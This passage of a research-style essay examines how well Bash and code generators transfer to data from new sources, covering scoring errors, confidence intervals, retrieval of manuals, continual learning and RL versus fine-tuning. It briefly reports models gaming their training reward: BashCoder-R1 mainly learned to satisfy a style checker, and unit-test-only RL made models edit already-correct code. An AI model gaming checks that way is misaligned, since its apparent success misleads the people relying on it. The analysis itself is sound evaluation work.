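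The 117 tasks from books and tutorials are closer to a new source, although the NL2Bash freelancers also collected commands from tutorials. A separate score for these tasks would therefore be valuable, but the paper gives only one pooled score for each model and method. The published test file has a column for difficulty but none for source. Westenfelder and colleagues also published their corrected version of InterCode, so someone could match the two files to recover most of the sources and then score each group separately.

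Such a comparison would have to account for task difficulty. The first 100 tasks in the file all have the lowest difficulty rating and include printing the working directory and the date, while InterCode started from the more complicated NL2Bash commands. If many of the easy tasks came from the books, models might score higher on the newer source because it is easier.

### Scoring the answers

Westenfelder and colleagues recommend a scoring method that combines execution with a language-model judge. As in InterCode, the scorer runs the model's command and the reference command in containers and compares their effects on the file system. GPT-4 then judges whether the model's command does the task, based on the request, both commands and both printed outputs, whereas InterCode compares the outputs as text.

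The paper claims that this method can determine whether commands are equivalent "with 95% confidence". The 95% is the method's accuracy on 600 test pairs, half of them equivalent and half easy non-equivalent ones, rather than a statistical confidence level.

The scores for the translation models come from a cheaper variant that uses an embedding model instead of GPT-4 to compare the outputs. It classified 90% of the 600 pairs correctly. It recognised 83% of the equivalent pairs and, judging by its precision, wrongly accepted about 2.6% of the non-equivalent ones.

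Jacobs and colleagues replaced the easy wrong commands with realistic mistakes, such as deleting every file when the request was to delete only text files. A version of the cheaper method then had an F1 score of 0.735. F1 combines the share of accepted commands that are right with the share of right commands that are accepted. With equal numbers of right and wrong commands, a method that accepts everything gets 0.667, so 0.735 is not much better. The researchers raised the score to 0.798 with a stronger embedding model, a stricter threshold, and rules that depend on whether a task should print something, change files, or both. They did not retest the GPT-4 judge because of the cost, so its 95% comes from the test with easy wrong commands.

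How much such errors matter can be estimated. If p is the true share of right answers, r the share of right answers that the scorer accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the measured score is

m = rp + w(1 − p)

If a scorer accepts 83% of right commands (r = 0.83) and 2.6% of wrong ones (w = 0.026), a measured score of 74% means that about 89% of the model's commands are right. An F1 of 0.735, with the same r and equal numbers of right and wrong commands, would put w at about 0.43, and the same score would then mean that about 78% are right. Both estimates are rough, and they would be lower for a model that writes commands in the style of the references, because the scorer would accept more of its right answers. To avoid relying on such assumptions, one can have people judge a random sample of a model's answers and report how often they disagree with the scorer.

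### The results by model and method

Westenfelder and colleagues tested eleven models in up to five ways. In the baseline, the prompt asked for a bare command. The other methods forced the answer to begin with a utility, extracted the command from a formatted answer, added 25 example pairs to the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on the training set. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

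| Model | Baseline | Forced utility | Extracted command | 25 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 19 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 39 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 51 | 53 | 56 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 10 | 5 | 35 | 36 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 21 | 6 | 50 | 44 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 26 | 6 | 58 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61 | 8 | 62 | 62 | 51 |
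| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | – | 67 | 69 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | – | 72 | 71 | – |
| GPT-4o | 74 | – | 73 | 73 | – |
| GPT-4 | 68 | – | 68 | 73 | – |

The largest improvement over the baseline, 32 points for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, came from extracting the command from the answer. Many of the model's answers already contained the right command, surrounded by other text. A low baseline score can thus reflect poor formatting, which has little to do with Bash or with a change of data source.

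Fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 11 points over the baseline, which Westenfelder and colleagues cite in support of their training data. But compared with simply extracting the command, fine-tuning lowered accuracy for six of the seven models, and the average fell from 48% to 39%. They suspect that the LoRA additions were too small for the larger models. Errors in the training pairs, which nobody had checked by hand, may also have contributed. Accuracy fell even though most of the test tasks come from a source that is also in the training data, which should have favoured the fine-tuned models.

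The test procedure also matters, because scores can't be compared across studies without knowing the full procedure. Jacobs and colleagues gave each model three turns per attempt, with feedback from the terminal, and counted a task as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded. With a simple prompt, Llama 3.1 8B solved 71% of the tasks, compared with 53% in the earlier study after extraction, while Llama 3.2 1B solved 21% instead of 32%. The newer Qwen3 14B reached 80%. These differences don't measure the effect of feedback alone, because the scoring rules and the set of valid tasks had also changed.

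### What to report

The most useful result is a complete transfer table, as in the Bash comparison by Fu and colleagues, with a separate column for each test source. A pooled score can hide any combination of good and bad results, as the NLC2CMD final score did. In this invented example, each source has 300 test tasks:

| Training data | Tested on source A | Tested on source B |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 60% ± 5.5 | 35% ± 5.4 |
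| Source B | 40% ± 5.5 | 50% ± 5.7 |

The model trained on A drops by 25 points when the test changes from A to B. But the model trained on B gets only 50% on B. Using that 50% as the reference score, we can attribute about 10 points of the drop to B's greater difficulty and 15 to the mismatch in training data. This assumes that the two training sets are similar in size and quality. If B's training set is too small to produce a good model, the reference score will be low and the mismatch will look smaller than it is.

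For a pre-trained model, the corresponding reference is the same model, either fine-tuned on some examples from the target source or given them in its prompt. The output should go through the same extraction step in both cases.

The margins in the table are 95% intervals. For a share p of n independent tasks, the margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 60% of 300 tasks right, the 95% margin of error is 5.5 percentage points either way. For the difference between scores on two such test sets, the margin is √2 times as large, about 7.8 points. A drop from 60% to 54% on a new set of 300 tasks could therefore be due to chance.

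Dividing a test set by source widens the margin of error for each group. At 60% correct, the margin would be about 6.9 points for 193 InterCode tasks and 8.9 for 117 book tasks, and the gap between the two groups would have to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. A margin of 3 points on a single source would require about 1,020 tasks, which would take about 340 hours at the pace of the team that needed 100 hours for 300 tasks.

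Two models tested on the same tasks can be compared more precisely, because only the tasks on which they differ matter. If b tasks are solved only by one model and c only by the other, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

GPT-4o's baseline score is 3 points above GPT-4o mini's, or about nine tasks. If GPT-4o solved 20 tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, and failed 11 that GPT-4o mini solved, the margin of error on the difference would be 3.6 points, too wide to tell which model is better. Publishing each model's result on every task would let others calculate the actual margin.

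These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful if a few people wrote many tasks each. Suppose ten people write 30 tasks each, and the model's success on two tasks by the same person has a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times as large, and the margin grows from 5.5 to about 8.7 points. Asking more people for fewer tasks each reduces this problem.

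The interval also applies only to the source that supplied the tasks. In text-to-SQL, Suhr and colleagues tested a network on eight older datasets, and its scores ranged from 0.5% to 41.6%. An interval calculated from any one of these datasets would not have predicted the scores on the others. Several moderately sized hold-out datasets are therefore usually a better test of how well a model generalises than a single large one.

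### How a hold-out dataset can mislead

A drop in score on a hold-out dataset may come from wrong labels rather than a failure to generalise, as it may have in the generated Bash dataset. Comparing the model with one trained on the target source doesn't correct for this, because the second model may have learned the same mistakes. Someone has to check the labels by hand. They should check a random sample that includes tasks the model passed, because corrections to failed tasks can only raise the score. Checking the passed tasks also reveals wrong answers that the scorer accepted.

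Different conventions, such as plain `ls` or `ls -l` for the same request, can also make acceptable answers look wrong. To measure this effect, the team can test the model again with a few examples of its convention in the prompt. These examples should not use the same utilities or templates as the test tasks. If the score rises sharply, the model could do the task and mainly didn't know what the team wanted. If the score hardly changes, the errors probably have another cause.

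A difference in difficulty between the hold-out set and the same-source test can make generalisation look better or worse than it is. *Code2LoRA* (2026) tests models on completing assertions, the lines in a software test that state an expected result. A fine-tuned model got 72.3% exactly right on projects created after the training data had been collected, compared with 55.1% and 61.3% on two same-source tests. The answers from the newer projects were easier to match exactly because they were shorter, with a median length of 7 characters instead of 12 or 13, so the higher score is not evidence of better generalisation. The paper's most advanced method beat this model by 5.2 and 3.2 points on the same-source tests but by only 1.8 on the newer projects, so part of its advantage did not carry over even though the raw scores rose.

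Finally, a hold-out dataset becomes a tuning set if researchers keep using it to make choices. Westenfelder and colleagues tried prompts with between 1 and 50 examples and kept 25 because it worked best. They also chose their fine-tuning settings by performance, and they don't name a separate validation set for either choice. If they used the 300 test tasks to make these choices, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

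For example, suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and their measured scores on 300 tasks vary independently. The best of the ten scores will be about 4.4 points too high on average. In practice the bias is smaller, because different settings tend to succeed on the same tasks. It is still better to divide the newly collected data in advance, make all choices on one part, and run the final system once on the other. Keeping the second part unpublished also makes it less likely to end up in the next model's training data.

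## What makes a code generator hold up on data from another source?

A developer whose model fails on requests from a new source can train it on more varied data, give it documentation or worked examples with each request, or change the training method. None of these removes every error, so the developer also has to limit the damage from a wrong command. Researchers have tested worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks from other sources. They have tested documentation and repeated fine-tuning mainly on utilities or libraries missing from the training data, using test examples from the same source as that data.

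### More varied training data

Training on a second source can weaken a model's reliance on patterns that hold only in the first. If half the training pairs came from NL2Bash and half from a source where only 10% of commands begin with `find`, always guessing `find` would get the first utility right about 37% of the time instead of 63%, so training would reward that guess less. A large new dataset may add little if it shares the old one's patterns. The dataset that Fu and colleagues generated could not weaken the reliance on `find`, because nearly 70% of its commands also begin with it.

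Testing a model on a source absent from its training data is the only way to tell whether variety in that data has helped. Fu and colleagues trained a model on both Bash datasets but didn't test it on a third source, so its scores don't show whether the variety helped.

With several sources, researchers can leave each one out in turn, train on the others and test on the one left out. Every model should train on the same number of pairs, to separate the effect of variety from that of size. Suppose a model trained on 20,000 pairs from source A gets 30% right on source C, and one trained on 20,000 pairs from source B gets 40%. If a model trained on 10,000 pairs from each gets 48%, it has learned something from the mixture that it did not learn from either source alone. If it gets 36%, mixing has only protected the developer against choosing the worse source.

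The training and test sources also have to be independent. The generated Bash dataset takes its utilities and phrasing from NL2Bash, so a fair test on NL2Bash would leave both datasets out of training. Westenfelder and colleagues' combined training set would suit such an experiment once someone traced which of its parts derive from others.

Mixing training data can help or hurt. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that training on several programming languages together improved their larger models in every test language. In text-to-SQL, however, adding Spider's training examples to BIRD's made a retrieval model worse on Spider itself.

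### Reading the manual before writing the command

A model trained from scratch can't learn a flag that never occurs in its training data, but the utility's manual page describes it. In *DocPrompting* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2022), a retriever searches a collection of documentation for passages relevant to the request, and a generator writes code from the request and those passages. Developers can add a new utility's manual to the collection without retraining either part.

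Let n be the request, D the whole collection, D̂ the retrieved passages and c the code. Zhou and colleagues approximate the probability of the code as

P(c | D, n) ≈ P(c | D̂, n) × P(D̂ | D, n)

The first factor is the probability that the generator writes the code given the selected passages, and the second is the probability that the retriever selects those passages. Even a perfect generator therefore depends on the retriever.

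For Bash, they collected 9,187 pairs from the tldr pages, covering 1,879 utilities, and divided them so that no utility in the test set occurs in the training set. The retriever used BM25, a keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words. It picked one manual and then ten paragraphs from that manual. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned most of the generators to use these paragraphs. They couldn't fine-tune Codex, so they gave it three examples in the prompt instead. Exact match ignores values that the user would fill in, such as file names:

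| Generator | Right utility, no manual | Right utility, with manual | Exact match, no manual | Exact match, with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 10.0% | 30.3% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| CodeT5 | 14.6% | 30.7% | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 14.6% | 27.6% | 3.1% | 9.1% |
| Codex | 27.5% | 31.2% | 8.9% | 9.3% |

The manuals helped the three smaller models much more than Codex, which had probably learned about many of the utilities already. (Zhou and colleagues used an older version of Codex because they suspected that the newer one had trained on the test set.)

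Finding the right manual was a major obstacle. On the development set, BM25 ranked it first for 32.8% of requests, close to how often the generators output the right utility on the test set. When Zhou and colleagues gave Codex the right utility, its output matched the reference for 22.4% of requests without the manual and 32.4% with it. Documentation is therefore more useful to someone who knows which utility to use but has forgotten its flags.

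This experiment changes the utilities but keeps the same community of writers and their style, so it does not test the model on another source. The retriever could also fail when the style changes. Keyword search found 59.9% of the needed documents among its first ten results for the tldr requests, but 9.7% for Python questions from Stack Overflow. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the results differ because tldr's writers worked from existing commands and manuals, while forum users describe a problem with little context. The two searches also cover different languages and collections, so style may not explain the whole gap. A retriever trained on matching questions and documents found 55.8% for the Python questions, but that training again requires examples from the target source.

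Later studies found that documentation helps most when the model has not already learned to use the library. *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) reports little benefit for strong commercial models on common Python libraries. Most retrieval methods improved results by 20.3% to 40.1% on tasks that use the 20 least common libraries in one dataset.

The form of the documentation matters too. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested four less common Python libraries. Removing the code examples from their documentation cut accuracy from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39, according to a summary in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026). A company that wants a model to use its private command-line tools should therefore probably document them with examples as well as lists of flags.

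Training a model to use a library can work better than giving it documentation. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), a model trained to use particular libraries wrote code without documentation. On 12 of 16 measures, it still beat models that were given the source code of the functions they needed. Retrieved usage examples consistently helped models without this training, but less than training did.

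### Training on one new library after another

Each round of training can damage what a model learned in earlier rounds. Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues measured this in *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), an early study with small models whose pre-training data they controlled. They started with 10 million Java methods and set aside those that used any of 50 chosen interfaces, which are named groups of library functions. They pre-trained a model with 110 million parameters on most of the remaining methods.

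The model had to predict the next library call from the code before it. It was right 72.9% of the time on familiar libraries and 40.8% on the withheld ones, where accuracy ranged from 23.8% for Android to 53.7% for security functions. The researchers had built the pre-training set themselves, so they could be much more confident than users of a commercial model that the withheld calls were not in the training data.

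They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of withheld libraries, one after another. Accuracy on the first group, general Java functions, rose from 49.9% to 57.4% after the model was fine-tuned on it, but fell to 51.7% after fine-tuning on the other four. Accuracy on the second group, security, rose from 53.7% to 60.9%, then fell to 54.2% after the later groups. Fine-tuning on later groups erased about three-quarters of the first group's gain and over nine-tenths of the second's.

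Mixing 200 stored examples from earlier groups into the training reduced the loss on security from 6.7 points to 3.0. Other methods reduced forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that had mattered most for earlier data. Keeping all the old examples eliminated forgetting on this task, but accuracy on the last group, a general-purpose library called Guava, was 42.8% instead of 50.5%. Weyssow and colleagues suspect that the growing store of old examples made it harder for the model to learn new ones.

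All the methods came from the same collection of GitHub code, so these results concern new libraries rather than a new source. The models were also far smaller than current ones, which may forget at a different rate.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Examples in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so they can't cause this kind of forgetting. How much they help depends on the task and on which examples are chosen. Westenfelder and colleagues put 25 Bash examples in the prompt, but on average this worked about as well as extracting the command from the model's answer.

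In *AuPair*, Mavalankar, Mansoor and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to repair faulty solutions to programming-contest problems, and chose examples for its prompt by measuring how much each one helped. They had a model attempt many repairs and kept those that passed more tests than the faulty program. They then used each pair of faulty and repaired programs as the only example in a prompt for every problem in a validation set, and recorded in a table how well each pair worked on each problem.

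The selection method takes the example with the highest average score, subtracts its scores from those of all the others, sets negative results to zero, and repeats. Suppose one example leads to perfect repairs of problems 1 and 2, a second does the same, and a third leads to a repair of only problem 3. After the method chooses the first example, the second example's scores fall to zero, so the method picks the third next. At test time, the model attempts each repair up to 32 times, using a different example each time, and the system keeps the program that passes the most tests.

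Mavalankar and colleagues selected examples on the contest site CodeForces using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then tested the same model on six other contest datasets. On all six, these examples beat both repeated repair attempts without them and a method in which the model first criticised its own code. On AtCoder, another contest site, the CodeForces examples worked as well as examples selected on AtCoder itself.

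The AtCoder result is especially useful because it compares different sources of examples on the same test problems, as a transfer table should. It doesn't quite show that changing the source did no harm, because CodeForces has nearly seven times as many problems. The method therefore had more examples to choose from, and their quality may have made up for a mismatch.

The datasets are also fairly similar, since all seven contain contest problems and LiveCodeBench takes many of its problems from AtCoder. Part of the benefit came from formatting, because Gemini 1.5 Pro's initial programs often broke rules they had to follow to run. But formatting can't explain everything, because 12 selected examples did as well as 32 random ones on CodeForces, and the random ones should have shown the format just as clearly.

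To use this method for Bash, a developer would need a way to choose among the attempts. Contest problems come with tests, but someone who asks for a shell command usually has none. The developer would have to write tests, use a model to judge the answers, or rely on a single attempt with one well-chosen example.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, including the style of whoever wrote them. Reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes a check, so it pushes the model less toward one source's style. This suggests that reinforcement learning should transfer better, unless the model learns habits that satisfy the check but don't help elsewhere. BashCoder-R1, for instance, improved mainly at satisfying the style checker that had supplied most of its reward.

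Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPER*, compared the two methods on a task close to everyday shell use, writing a Bash script that installs everything a Python project needs. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on projects from the EnvBench benchmark. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 2,500 scripts by a larger Qwen model and kept only scripts that had run with an exit status of zero, the same filter Fu and colleagues applied to their generated commands.

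Running every script in its own container during reinforcement learning would have taken a lot of computing resources, so GPT-4.1 predicted each script's exit status and number of missing imports instead. The reward was −1 if there was no script, 0 if GPT-4.1 predicted failure, and otherwise 1 minus 0.01 for each predicted missing import, with a minimum of 0.

They tested the models on withheld EnvBench projects and on Repo2Run, which has 420 other Python projects and a different test of success. They also used Terminal-Bench, whose 80 tasks include compiling code and setting up servers. A task counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, or one of ten on Terminal-Bench:

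| Training of Qwen3-8B | Withheld EnvBench projects (of 96) | Repo2Run (of 420) | Terminal-Bench (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| Supervised only | 6 | 98 | 2 |
| Reinforcement only | 6 | 77 | 9 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 6 | 103 | 4 |

Training carried over to Repo2Run, where the share of solved projects rose from 7.6% to 24.5%. Supervised fine-tuning alone did better on Repo2Run than reinforcement learning alone. But Repo2Run is fairly close to the training data, since both benchmarks use Python projects from GitHub and the prompt and base system stayed the same.

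The supervised model did worse than the original on Terminal-Bench. Kovrigin and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to write a whole script at once, whereas the benchmark requires it to run commands, read the results and continue. But they conclude that the trained models still performed reasonably on Terminal-Bench and had become better at working in a terminal. That is hard to reconcile with the fully trained model's fall from 8 tasks to 4.

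These numbers are too small for firm conclusions. If only four tasks changed result, and each was equally likely to change either way, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The gain from reinforcement learning alone is a single task. The results suggest that supervised fine-tuning is riskier when the format changes, but they don't show that reinforcement learning improves general terminal skills.

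Reinforcement learning can also do harm. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models to repair programs with one or more single-line bugs. One version received a reward only if the repaired program passed its unit tests. Another, called PreciseCoder, received two-thirds of its reward for passing the tests and one-third for repairing the faults without unnecessary edits. To check whether an edit was a real repair, the researchers substituted it for the corresponding correct lines in the reference solution and reran the tests.

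They then tested the models on five benchmarks outside the repair training. The figures are percentages solved:

| Model | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | CruxEval | DebugBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 43.2 | 42.4 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 67.0 |
| 4B, unit tests only | 44.2 | 49.8 | 86.6 | 64.6 | 75.5 |
| 4B, PreciseCoder | 46.5 | 53.3 | 92.1 | 90.5 | 72.9 |
| 9B, before training | 45.7 | 45.2 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 75.3 |
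| 9B, unit tests only | 48.4 | 52.6 | 92.7 | 91.6 | 78.6 |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 47.6 | 57.9 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 77.1 |

When unit tests were the only reward, the 4B model lost 21.3 points on CruxEval, which tests whether a model understands what short programs do when run. Its other four scores held or rose, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop. The first two benchmarks are also weaker evidence of transfer, because the training programs came from other problems in the same collections.

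The 9B model gained on all five tests, including CruxEval. The unit-test version appears to have been trained only once at each size, so the CruxEval loss seen at a smaller size could be due to model size or to chance in a single run. In either case, rewarding correct behaviour did not reliably protect skills that the training tasks didn't exercise.

Zhan and colleagues found a more consistent side effect when they asked the models to repair 1,512 programs that were already correct. After training on unit tests alone, the 4B model left 19.3% of these programs unchanged, down from 30.6%, and the 9B model also became more likely to edit correct code. Every training program had contained a bug, so it had always been right to look for something to change. The 4B version of PreciseCoder was trained on the same faulty programs but left 48.0% of the correct ones unchanged.

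The researchers also tried filling the gap in the training data by adding 1,055 correct programs to the unit-test training and rewarding the model for leaving them alone. The 4B model got better at this, leaving 73.7% of the correct test programs unchanged, but its success on faulty programs, the original task, fell from 55.1% to 50.6%.

On SWE-bench Verified, which comes from different projects and requires larger changes, the 9B model solved 25.9% of tasks before training, 28.1% after unit-test training and 32.7% as PreciseCoder. Contamination may have raised all three scores, but it can't easily explain the differences, because all three versions had the same pre-training. These results are better evidence of transfer to another source than those on BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench.

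### Limiting the damage from wrong commands

A system can test a command in a sandbox, such as a container with copies of the user's files, before running it on the originals. This protection doesn't depend on the request resembling the training data, so a change of source doesn't directly weaken it. But a trial run can still miss errors. If the sandbox lacks a file that the command would have deleted, the command will look harmless. A command that changes a remote server may fail in the sandbox or, if the sandbox has network access, do real damage.

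The system can also ask the user to confirm the command. Showing only the command is a weak safeguard, because someone who has forgotten the syntax may not notice `-amin -60` in place of `-amin +60`. A list of the files the command would delete is easier to judge, and the sandbox can produce one. An English explanation by the same model is less dependable because it may contain the same misunderstanding as the command, much as back-translation could describe unfamiliar flags wrongly.

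Some errors can be caught without the user's judgement. In one Python example from *DocPrompting*, the retriever returned the pages for two related functions, and the model gave one function an argument that belonged to the other. Zhou and colleagues suggest filtering out invalid arguments. A Bash system could do the same by checking flags against the installed manual pages. This would also work for new utilities, but it would not catch a valid flag that does the wrong thing.

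The remaining option is for the model to abstain. Zhan and colleagues tested a related kind of restraint, involving unnecessary edits rather than unfamiliar requests. When the prompt told models to return code unchanged if they found no bug, the untrained 4B model left 68.3% of correct programs alone, up from 30.6%. They tested this prompt only on correct programs, so the result doesn't show how often it would also make a model ignore a real bug.

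A system that can abstain needs a threshold for when to answer. If a right command scores 1, a wrong one scores −k, and no answer scores 0, the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a harmless listing with k = 1 and 95% for a deletion with k = 19.

Answering only above a confidence threshold works only if the model's probabilities are accurate on the new source. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −19. A model that is 98% confident about each of a group of deletions but right on only 60% of them would answer every one, at an average value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 19 = −7. The developer should therefore set the threshold on a hold-out dataset from another source, since a same-source test could make the model's confidence look more reliable than it is.

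A code generator could also decide when to abstain by measuring how unfamiliar a request is. In the arithmetic experiments by Voigt and colleagues, the formulas that models failed on were farther from the training data on average. But in the news text that Søgaard and colleagues tested, a simple classifier could barely tell the new source from the old one, even though accuracy fell on the new source. A detector that relied on similar signals would have missed most of those errors.

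One NLC2CMD team lowered its stated confidence on requests it expected to get wrong, which is close to abstaining. The competition's score pools requests from NL2Bash with requests from elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether the team could also predict its failures on requests from outside NL2Bash.
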